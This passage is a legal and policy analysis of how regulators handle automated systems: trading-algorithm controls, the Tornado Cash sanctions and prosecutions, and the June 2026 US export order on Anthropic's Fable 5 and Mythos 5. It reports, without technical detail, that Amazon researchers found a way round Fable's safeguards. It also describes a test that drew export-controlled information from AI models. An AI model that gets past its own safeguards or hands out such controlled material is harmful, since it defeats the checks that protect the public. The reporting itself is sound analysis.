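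On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for examiners. Despite the name, it covers the generative and agentic AI that banks already use. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes several measures that resemble the rules for trading algorithms, including restricted permissions, human approval for important decisions, and records good enough to reconstruct what an agent did. It also raises the question of how a bank would suspend an agent and reverse a harmful action.

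The framework ranks uses by their consequences and by how much the system acts on its own. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* explains that a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This sensibly corrects the model-risk guidance, which excludes most rule-based software. Knight's order router followed fixed rules, so it would probably not have counted as a model even if Knight had been a bank.

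But the framework creates no new requirements. It sets out what examiners should consider, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. American banks therefore have no binding federal rule on testing or stopping AI agents as specific as the Market Access Rule, although their general duties to operate safely and protect customers still apply.

### Have the rules reduced disruptions?

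The Market Access Rule had been in force for over a year when Knight failed, so adopting it was not enough. Whether brokers' compliance improved after the case is harder to establish, because an accident that a limit prevents usually leaves no public trace, and only the broker knows how many mistaken orders its system rejected.

A good test of the rule would compare similar firms with and without it, but all American brokers came under it at about the same time. From 2013, exchanges also introduced price bands for individual shares, which pause trading if the price moves too far too fast. Fewer extreme price swings after that could be due to the bands, the brokers' limits or calmer markets.

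The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reviewed the MiFID II rules on algorithmic trading in 2021 and concluded that they had broadly met their objectives. It drew heavily on responses to a public consultation, which are useful for finding rules that don't work in practice but can't show how many disruptions the regime prevented.

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in pieces over the day, and the algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. European share prices fell briefly. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024, partly because it had no control that would have rejected the whole order.

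Citigroup's controls therefore prevented most of a potentially enormous loss, even though they were badly designed. The algorithm also sold gradually, which gave the trader time to notice, whereas Knight's program had sent its orders as fast as it could.

A firm can also set its limits so high that they prevent almost nothing. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million after errors at the firm had caused several sudden price moves. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill had set a limit of 5 million shares per order, more than sixty times the normal daily volume.

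There is good evidence that well-set automatic limits make trading accidents smaller. There is much less evidence on how much the legal duty to install them has reduced the number of accidents, because firms also have strong financial reasons to do so. The rules probably matter most at firms that would otherwise have left the limits out to save money or time.

### What operator duties depend on

Financial regulators can enforce these duties partly because they know who the operators are. A broker must register to do business and must keep records for inspectors. The SEC could examine Knight's emails, servers and written procedures after the failure, and it could have restricted the firm's business. A hobbyist who runs a program at home has no registration to lose, but he still has to trade shares through a registered broker.

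Trading also passes through a limited number of exchanges. Every trading algorithm must produce orders that an exchange can read, with a price and a quantity, so a broker can check an order without understanding the algorithm. The rules therefore work even when the software is secret, and the CFTC could abandon source-code inspection without giving up on pre-trade controls.

The harm from a trading error is also relatively easy to measure. A firm can set a limit in dollars and calculate within seconds how close it is. Knight's own shareholders bore most of its loss, which gave other brokers a much stronger reason to improve their controls than its $12 million penalty did. An operator whose mistakes mainly hurt other people has less reason to spend money on prevention.

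Finally, exchanges can pause trading and cancel some trades afterward, though even in finance the power to cancel is limited. Exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved the most. They let the other trades stand because the traders on the other side had relied on them, and Knight had to sell the unwanted shares at a loss.

Proposals for audits and monitoring duties on AI developers borrow from this regime, but AI agents can cause harm that has no price and that no exchange can cancel. A bank may be able to reverse a payment that an agent sent to the wrong account, but if the agent emails thousands of customers' records to a stranger, shutting it down won't get the records back.

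## The Tornado Cash cryptocurrency mixer

A regulator can impose duties on a system's operator only if somebody operates the system. Tornado Cash is a program that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace, and since 2020 nobody has been able to change its main parts or switch them off. The US government nevertheless put it on a sanctions list in August 2022, and Dutch and American prosecutors charged some of its developers.

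### How the mixer hid payments

Tornado Cash runs mainly on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record of transactions kept on thousands of computers. The record shows the amount of each payment and the addresses that sent and received it. It doesn't name the owners of the addresses, but anyone who learns who owns an address can look up all its payments.

A mixer breaks this trail by pooling money. Each user pays the same sum into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Whoever has the code can later withdraw that sum to a different address. The program checks that the code belongs to a deposit nobody has withdrawn yet, without revealing which one. The public record still shows every deposit and withdrawal, but not which deposit funded which withdrawal. In a pool with 1,000 deposits from different people, an observer has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of guessing which deposit funded a given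 withdrawal. Each deposit makes the others harder to trace, so lawful users help to hide criminals' money.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) described several lawful users of Tornado Cash. Tyler Almeida used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Kevin Vitale started using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency dealings to his home address. But North Korea's Lazarus Group also used mixers to launder stolen cryptocurrency that helped pay for the country's weapons programmes. According to the opinion, nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had links to money laundering.

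### What nobody could change

The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when a user sends them a transaction. The author of a smart contract can keep the power to alter it or give up that power permanently. The Tornado Cash developers, including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, uploaded their first contracts in 2019. In 2020 they gave up control of at least twenty contracts, including the pools, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants.

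After that, the developers could not stop a thief's withdrawal, return stolen money or close a pool, even if a court ordered them to. They had no more power over the pools than an AI developer has over copies of model weights it has published.

People still ran other parts of the system, including a website that made the pools easy to use, and some contracts could still be changed. One of these contracts kept a register of relayers, third parties who processed withdrawals for a fee. Part of that fee usually went to people who had locked a token called TORN into another contract. TORN holders could vote on optional features but not on the pools.

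### The Treasury's designation

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, listed Tornado Cash. The listing froze any Tornado Cash property under American control and barred Americans from dealing with it. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) said that the mixer had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019. It itemised three sums:

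- over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group;
- more than $96 million from the theft at Harmony Bridge in June 2022;
- at least $7.8 million from the theft at Nomad that August.

These add up to about $559 million. The $7 billion seems to be close to the total that had passed through the mixer, lawful or not. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, linked about $1.5 billion of it to crime.

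Brian Nelson, a senior Treasury official, said that Tornado Cash had repeatedly failed to impose effective controls. By then nobody could add controls to the pools. The developers had begun blocking sanctioned addresses on the website in April 2022, but users could reach the pools without it.

The listing also led GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to remove the project's code. In September OFAC explained that Americans could still copy, discuss and publish the code if they avoided prohibited transactions, and GitHub restored it.

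### What happened to users and pools

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, compared activity before and after the announcement, using data from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
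| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The price of TORN fell by about 60% within days, which suggests that traders had not expected the listing. Use dropped so suddenly that government action almost certainly caused most of the decline, but that action went beyond sanctions. Dechert's *OFAC Sanctions Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) notes that Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days after the announcement. The main websites also went offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments involving the listed addresses. It is therefore impossible to tell from the figures how many users left because they feared punishment and how many left because the mixer had become harder to access.

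The pools' balances recovered better than the traffic. After a rush of withdrawals in August 2022, deposits gradually built up again. Brownworth and colleagues found that every pool except the largest held more on average after the sanctions than before, and concluded that the mixer remained viable. But by their estimates, the three smaller pools gained about 2,360 ether (Ethereum's currency) in total while the largest lost about 4,310, so the pools together held about 1,950 less. The pre-sanctions average also includes months in 2020 when the pools were new, which makes the recovery look stronger.

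Activity on Tornado Cash would not have fallen to zero even if every American had obeyed, because US sanctions do not bind most foreigners. Addresses do not show nationality, so the economists could measure only whether people stopped using Tornado Cash or processing its transactions, not whether anyone broke the law.

### The companies that process transactions

A payment on Ethereum takes effect only when someone includes it in a block, a batch of transactions added to the record. Specialists called builders usually assemble blocks and offer them, with a fee, to a randomly chosen participant called a proposer, who picks one. If all builders or all proposers had refused Tornado Cash transactions, the pools would have stopped working even though nobody could change their code.

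At first, most large block builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions. On 17 August 2023, a federal judge in Texas ruled that the sanctions were lawful, and by the end of that month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun excluding the mixer's transactions. Titan Builder, which made about a tenth of all blocks, then handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the large builders still processed. The ruling changed builders' behaviour more than the previous year of sanctions had, but one willing builder was enough to keep the mixer working. The total share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions fell only slightly after the ruling, and the statistical evidence for that fall is weak.

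Proposers did not change their practice. The two largest, with about 40% of blocks between them, kept accepting blocks with Tornado Cash transactions, while some others never did. Two of the economists note in *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) that blocks with these transactions paid 15% to 23% less in fees. They infer that the large proposers acted on principle rather than for money. But a proposer who always takes the best offer, whatever is in the block, would also accept some Tornado Cash transactions, because the best offer sometimes comes from a builder like Titan that includes them. The lower average fees therefore don't rule out a financial motive.

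### Van Loon and the meaning of property

Six users, including Almeida and Vitale, had challenged the sanctions in Texas in September 2022. The sanctions rested mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the trial judge deferred to OFAC's broad definition of property and held that the organisation of TORN holders had an interest in the pools because it earned revenue from them.

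On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision. In June the Supreme Court had told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies, so the panel started with the ordinary meaning of property, which is something a person can own and keep others from using. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains that nobody owns the unchangeable pools or can exclude anyone from them. The Lazarus Group could still use them after the listing.

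OFAC's definition of property also included contracts and services. The court held that the pools were neither, even though they are called "smart contracts". A contract needs at least two parties, but the pools have "only one party in play" (quoted by the property-law blog Inverse Condemnation). The court also held that the pools were not a service merely because people could use them as a tool.

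Willett called the government's worries about money laundering "undeniably legitimate" and suggested that Congress might update the law. The court based its ruling on a statute, not the Constitution, so Congress could give the Treasury the power it lacked. OFAC also kept its power to sanction people and freeze their own money.

The ruling covers only contracts that nobody can change. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) stresses the difference between these and contracts that an operator can still update. The ruling gives developers an incentive to give up the power to fix a program, since keeping that power may leave the program open to sanctions. The makers of file-sharing software had a similar incentive before *Grokster*. A court could reduce the incentive by asking why the developers gave up control, but the judges in *Van Loon* did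 not have to ask.

On 21 March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list, citing the new legal and policy questions the case had raised. It kept Semenov on the list. The Treasury argued that the removal made the lawsuit pointless, but the trial judge disagreed because officials had not promised to keep the mixer off the list. In April he declared the designation unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

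### Pertsev's conviction in the Netherlands

None of this settled whether the developers had committed crimes. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* gives the laundered amount as $2.2 billion, though other reports give $1.2 billion. The court also ordered the seizure of his Porsche and cryptocurrency worth €1.9 million.

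Pertsev argued that he could not control what an automatic system did. The court answered that he and his partners were responsible for the result because the system worked as they had designed it. They had chosen to remove their own ability to intervene, and the court would not accept the lack of control as an excuse. Judge Henrieke Slaar called Tornado Cash "by its nature and design, a tool intended for criminals". That description is difficult to reconcile with the lawful users in *Van Loon*, but the argument about design does not depend on it. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 he left custody under electronic monitoring to prepare his case.

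### Storm's trial in New York

American authorities arrested Storm in August 2023 and charged him with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. After a four-week trial, a jury convicted him in August 2025 of the money transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the other two charges.

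Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that the laundering charge concerned more than $1 billion in stolen cryptocurrency. It describes the sanctions charge as concerning Storm's conduct after the August 2022 listing. When the Justice Department announced the charges, however, it emphasised the months before the listing, when the Lazarus Group was moving money from an address already under sanctions. The department alleged that the developers had privately agreed that their new screening of the website would be ineffective.

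Prosecutors based their case against Storm on what he did besides writing the pools' code, which they did not claim was enough to convict him. He and his partners ran and updated the website that most people used, paid for the services behind it and earned money as the mixer grew. They also knew that hackers were among the users. On this view, Tornado Cash was a business in which only the pools ran automatically, and its owners could have stopped running the rest.

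Storm's lawyers replied that he had published software, and that publishing software isn't running a money business. He never held users' money and could not move it. Guidance from the Treasury's financial crimes bureau in 2019 had said that suppliers of anonymising software are not money transmitters, but that people who run an anonymising service are. The lawyers also said that maintaining a lawful tool for ordinary users does not make someone a partner of the criminals who also use it.

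The defence's argument is weakest on the website, which looks more like a service than a publication because its owners host and update it. The prosecution's argument is weaker on control over the money, because Storm could not refuse a suspicious transfer as a bank can, and could only make the pools less convenient to reach. But before the trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla ruled that a money transmitter need not control its customers' funds, a ruling that Storm's lawyers can challenge on appeal.

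### The hearing of April 2026

Storm asked Failla to acquit him on all three charges for lack of evidence. At a hearing on 9 April 2026, she asked prosecutor Ban Arad whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime. He said no, but when she asked about maintaining it, he suggested that it could be. "You were better off before you started talking," she replied, though she warned both sides not to read much into her questions.

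The defence relied on *Cox*, the Supreme Court's copyright ruling from two weeks earlier, to argue that knowing about misuse does not prove an intention to help. Prosecutors said that *Cox* bore "no resemblance" to the case, because Storm had run and updated the service while collecting millions in fees. *Cox* interprets civil copyright law, so it does not bind the court in this criminal case. Its reasoning is more useful to Storm on the laundering charge than on the money transmitting charge, on which he was convicted. The money transmitting offence can cover someone who transmits money knowing that it comes from crime, and prosecutors relied on that version at trial.

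According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, one prosecutor also caused a brief stir at the hearing by implying that people whose funds had mixed with criminals' money might be liable too. Taken literally, that could make Almeida liable for his donation to Ukraine.

The two sides also disputed whether the case belonged in New York. Prosecutors pointed to investors there and to a cloud service that used a Manhattan bank. Roman Sterlingov, who ran an earlier mixer called Bitcoin Fog, had raised a similar objection in his own case. An appeals court in Washington rejected it and upheld his conviction, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. But Sterlingov's customers had sent their money to a service he operated, so his case is a weak guide to how courts would treat code that nobody controls.

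Failla did not rule at the hearing. Prosecutors had requested a retrial on the laundering and sanctions charges between 5 and 12 October 2026. If she acquitted Storm of those two charges, the constitutional ban on trying someone twice would permanently end the case on them, but prosecutors could appeal if she threw out the jury's guilty verdict.

### Justice Department policy and proposed laws

Meanwhile, the Justice Department had become more lenient toward developers. In April 2025 it told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers for their users' crimes or for unknowingly breaking regulations. After Storm's verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a department official, said that writing code without bad intent was not a crime and that the department would not approve new charges over truly decentralised software that only automates transactions between users.

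This policy is in tension with the case against Storm, and 66 organisations have asked the government to drop the prosecution. Crypto Valley Journal says the policy directly contradicts the case, but Galeotti was talking about new charges and made an exception for bad intent, which prosecutors say they can prove. A later administration could also withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

A statute would protect developers more reliably. The CLARITY Act, a bill on cryptocurrency markets that the House passed in July 2025, included a provision that would stop the government from treating developers as money transmitters if they cannot control users' funds. Another bill, introduced that August, would similarly narrow the criminal offence itself. The CLARITY Act was still under debate in March 2026, when Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* reported that a prominent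 cryptocurrency founder opposed it, citing developers' liability. Such protection would address the charge on which the jury convicted Storm, but prosecutors could still charge a developer with conspiring to launder money or evade sanctions.

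## Export controls applied to AI models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against two AI models, and their developer switched them off within hours, which nobody could have done with the software the Treasury sanctioned in the Tornado Cash case. The department had put AI models on its control list once before, in January 2025, but never enforced that entry.

### Entry 4E091

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that extended controls on advanced chips worldwide. It also added entry 4E091, which covers model weights, to the Commerce Control List. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors. Buyers who accepted security conditions would still get the best American models and the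 chips to train them.

The entry covered a model only if its developer had used at least 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) to train it. A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips, would reach that total in about four months if each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A developer knows the operation count before release, so BIS would not have had to test what a model could do. But developers keep learning to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold goes out of date, as the 40-bit limit on encryption keys did.

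JD Supra reported that the entry applied only to closed-weight models, those whose weights the developer has not published. BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds a practical reason, which is that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. A developer could therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them online for everyone.

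Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the Commerce Department's complaint that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". BIS never enforced 4E091 but did not formally remove it until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

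The rule's entry was still in the regulations in June 2026, although Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that President Trump rescinded the rule as soon as he returned to office. The department did not rely on the entry when it acted against Anthropic.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. The company offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards. It offered Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. On 12 June, the company received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

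It was an "is informed" letter. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but this one restricted two products for every foreign buyer. Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before any export, "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists the transactions covered:

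- sending or taking a model out of the United States;
- sending it from one foreign country to another;
- transferring it within a foreign country;
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States.

The last item included Anthropic's own foreign staff, unless they were permanent residents.

Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

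The second power is a poor fit for an order that treated a Canadian programmer and a Russian intelligence officer the same way. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing diversion to foreign militaries, but they call the order's worldwide reach unprecedented. For the first power, Congress requires an interagency and public notice process, and on 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

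Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

A provider can ask for passports or admit only vetted organisations, though not for hundreds of millions of users in one evening. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, therefore overstated the difficulty when it called compliance "completely impossible" because users register with little more than an email address and can disguise their location. Its stronger argument is that an American with permission to use the model could still forward its answers to anyone abroad.

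### What the government and Anthropic dispute

The government and Anthropic agree that officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way round some of Fable's safeguards. They disagree about how serious the flaw was and how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's version. Unnamed officials added details in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic published two statements, and an unnamed source close to the company spoke to Fox Business.

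| Disputed point | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass exposed | The full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 | Routine defensive work that weaker models can also do |
| The request before the order | Officials asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and it refused | Officials asked it to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes and gave no details, and it never refused to fix anything |
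| Access to its leaders | The company said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, could not be reached | Executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |

Anthropic has published more evidence than the government has. It reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. The company ran these tests itself and had a stake in the result. Anthropic's 12 June statement had mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", not the exploit code.

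Its view has some outside support. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a security researcher who saw Amazon's findings described them as defensive research. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the order.

The government published no technical evidence, so outsiders cannot check the claim that the bypass was serious. Such secrecy is common in these cases. Officials also gave different reasons for the order. Sacks presented it as a response to a flaw that Anthropic would not fix. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which a fix to Fable would not have achieved. According to one report, based on a single source, officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities.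 Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. These facts make it reasonable to suspect unequal treatment, but they do not establish why Lutnick acted. Officials had some reason to take Amazon's warning seriously, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

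### How the department lifted the controls

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations named in an annex, including those organisations' foreign employees. He left the restrictions on Fable in place and reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). That same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported.

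A third letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models. Public access to Fable returned the next day (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick based the decision on commitments from Anthropic, which Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists:

- to look for security risks and report them;
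- to work with the government on how it releases current and future models;
- to disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but blocks harmless coding requests more often. It promised government evaluators early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

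R Street notes that an executive order of 2 June expressly ruled out mandatory licensing for the most advanced models. Yet ten days later Anthropic needed a licence to keep its new models on the market, and it had to negotiate over future releases to get the requirement lifted. Congress had set no standard for what the department could ask in return for lifting the requirement.

### Are weights, outputs or access an export?

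The order was lawful only if export law covers the models and if letting a foreigner use one counts as exporting it. That depends on whether the weights, an individual output, or only access to a running model crosses the border.

Weights are the easiest part of an AI model for the government to regulate through export controls. A file in the United States is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) even if no control list covers it, and sending it abroad is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might use the exemption for published software. That argument looks weak, because Anthropic let the public use Fable but never published its weights.

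Foreign staff inside the United States are a harder case, because a deemed export requires the release of technology or source code. If weights count as machine-readable object code, giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco is not a deemed export. To count as technology, weights must be required for the development, production or use of some other item, and Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that Lutnick did not name one. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology, since the weights and the model's architecture together make up the whole working model. Either way, an order limited to weights would hardly have affected the public, because Fable's users never receive the weights.

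A model's individual answers can also be exports. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law controls technical information based on its content, whether an engineer or a model produced it. If an American model gives a user in China controlled details of a radar component, the company that runs the model is probably the exporter. Civil penalties do not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if the user had tricked the model.

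The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on US arms-export rules to test whether AI models would produce export-controlled information. They asked models from four American developers straightforward questions, and every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one category of weapons or related equipment. The test did not establish whether the answers were accurate, because nobody built anything from them.

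The exemption for published information covers many of a model's answers, because these often repeat public information. It is less likely to cover a new combination of facts written for one user. A company can't easily sort these cases in real time, because an expert may need hours to classify one piece of information and users can lie about their nationality.

Rozenshtein suggests that answers useful for cyberattacks might be controlled in the same way. But the rules on intrusion software do not list exploits, and they exempt information that people share to get a flaw fixed. An order based on outputs would therefore have had to identify particular kinds of answers, and probably particular countries. Lutnick's order instead covered whole models. Rozenshtein thinks the department could defend that only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers.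 The two sides dispute whether the filters could.

The government's case is weakest where it rests on access alone. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using a program on a remote server does not export the program, and the opinions were still on its website in June 2026. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets text back, without seeing the weights or the code. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because nobody has yet revealed anything.

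The department's best reply is that access to a model may be nearly as useful as its weights if a foreign laboratory can copy much of the model's ability through distillation. In distillation, someone trains another model on the first model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this.

Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison works for foreigners inside the United States but not for users abroad, because sending object code to another country is an ordinary export. For users abroad, Anthropic's better argument is that it sends them no code. Distillation also takes an enormous number of queries, so it is a better reason to limit bulk use than to stop a Canadian lawyer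 from asking one question.

BIS can change its interpretation because an advisory opinion is not a statute. But a court would decide for itself what "export" and "release" mean, as the judges in *Van Loon* did with "property".

Sanctions law covers services more naturally than export controls do, and the Treasury's Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud services. But the main sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers. Harvard Law Review concludes that sanctions would have been an even weaker basis for the order.

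### The lawsuit of 23 June

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable, and some of its programmers are Canadians who work in Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the authority granted by the Export Control Reform Act. It needed a claim this strong because the act exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual grounds on which courts review agencies. Legion also relied on the protection for informational materials.

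The department lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on Legion's arguments since. The government could argue that the case is now moot. Legion could respond, as the users of Tornado Cash did, that officials have not promised to keep the restrictions lifted. Lutnick's third letter would help Legion, because in it he expressly kept the power to reimpose them.

### Controlling a capability or controlling what a model adds

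Even with clear legal authority, officials would have to decide which models are dangerous enough to restrict. Hoefer describes two approaches. Under a capability-based approach, a government controls any model that can do something sensitive, such as find serious software flaws. Under an incremental-risk approach, it controls a model only if the model lets an adversary do materially more than other tools already allow.

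A capability-based rule is easier to apply because officials need to test only the model itself. It also lets them act early, which matters because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But nearly every advanced model can do something sensitive, so the rule could cover the whole industry.

An incremental rule restricts fewer models and avoids blocking American products when foreign ones are just as good. Export law already lets BIS relax a control when comparable items are available abroad. But an incremental rule is hard to apply because officials need current knowledge of every competing model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models before release, but the government has published no standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

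The incremental approach can also miss a series of small improvements. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, none may cross the line, even though the tenth is far more dangerous than the first. Officials could instead compare every model with the tools available on a fixed date, but that would amount to a capability threshold.

Anthropic relied on the incremental approach when it argued that other models could do what Amazon had reported. Most of the models it cited were American, and the department could in principle have restricted those too. The strongest comparison was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, because an American order could not withdraw it.

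However, the tests covered only the reported technique. Anthropic says Mythos finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, and Fable uses the same underlying model. A much broader bypass of Fable's safeguards could therefore give attackers capabilities they didn't already have. Officials who accepted the incremental approach could still have supported the order if they believed Amazon's technique led to such a bypass. Anthropic says the technique did not, and that nobody had found a bypass of that kind by the end of June.

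The department could publish its choice as a rule. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest using a temporary category of the control list, once officials have worked out which technical features concern them. Developers could then check before launch whether their models need a licence. In June, Anthropic learned three days after releasing its models that they needed one.

### The November rule on remote access to chips

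BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 also concerns remote access, but to computing power. Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips can rent time on them in other countries. Since 2023 the United States has required licences for chips going to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The new rule extends the restrictions to data centres that rent capacity to such companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as preventing companies from getting round existing restrictions through third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

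A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to these companies. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives roughly 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

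Suppose a Japanese company with two data centres plans to rent 500 H100s at one site and 400 at the other to a Chinese carmaker. If the sites are linked and work as a single pool, their 900 chips total 14.4 million units (900 × 16,000), and the company's chip supplier needs a licence. Otherwise, each site stays below the threshold.

The rule makes suppliers ask who the data centre's customers are. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS will presume a supplier knows of the forbidden use if the data centre won't provide enough information. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those suggesting products to shoppers, is exempt if the company files a report. Data centres that already serve these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

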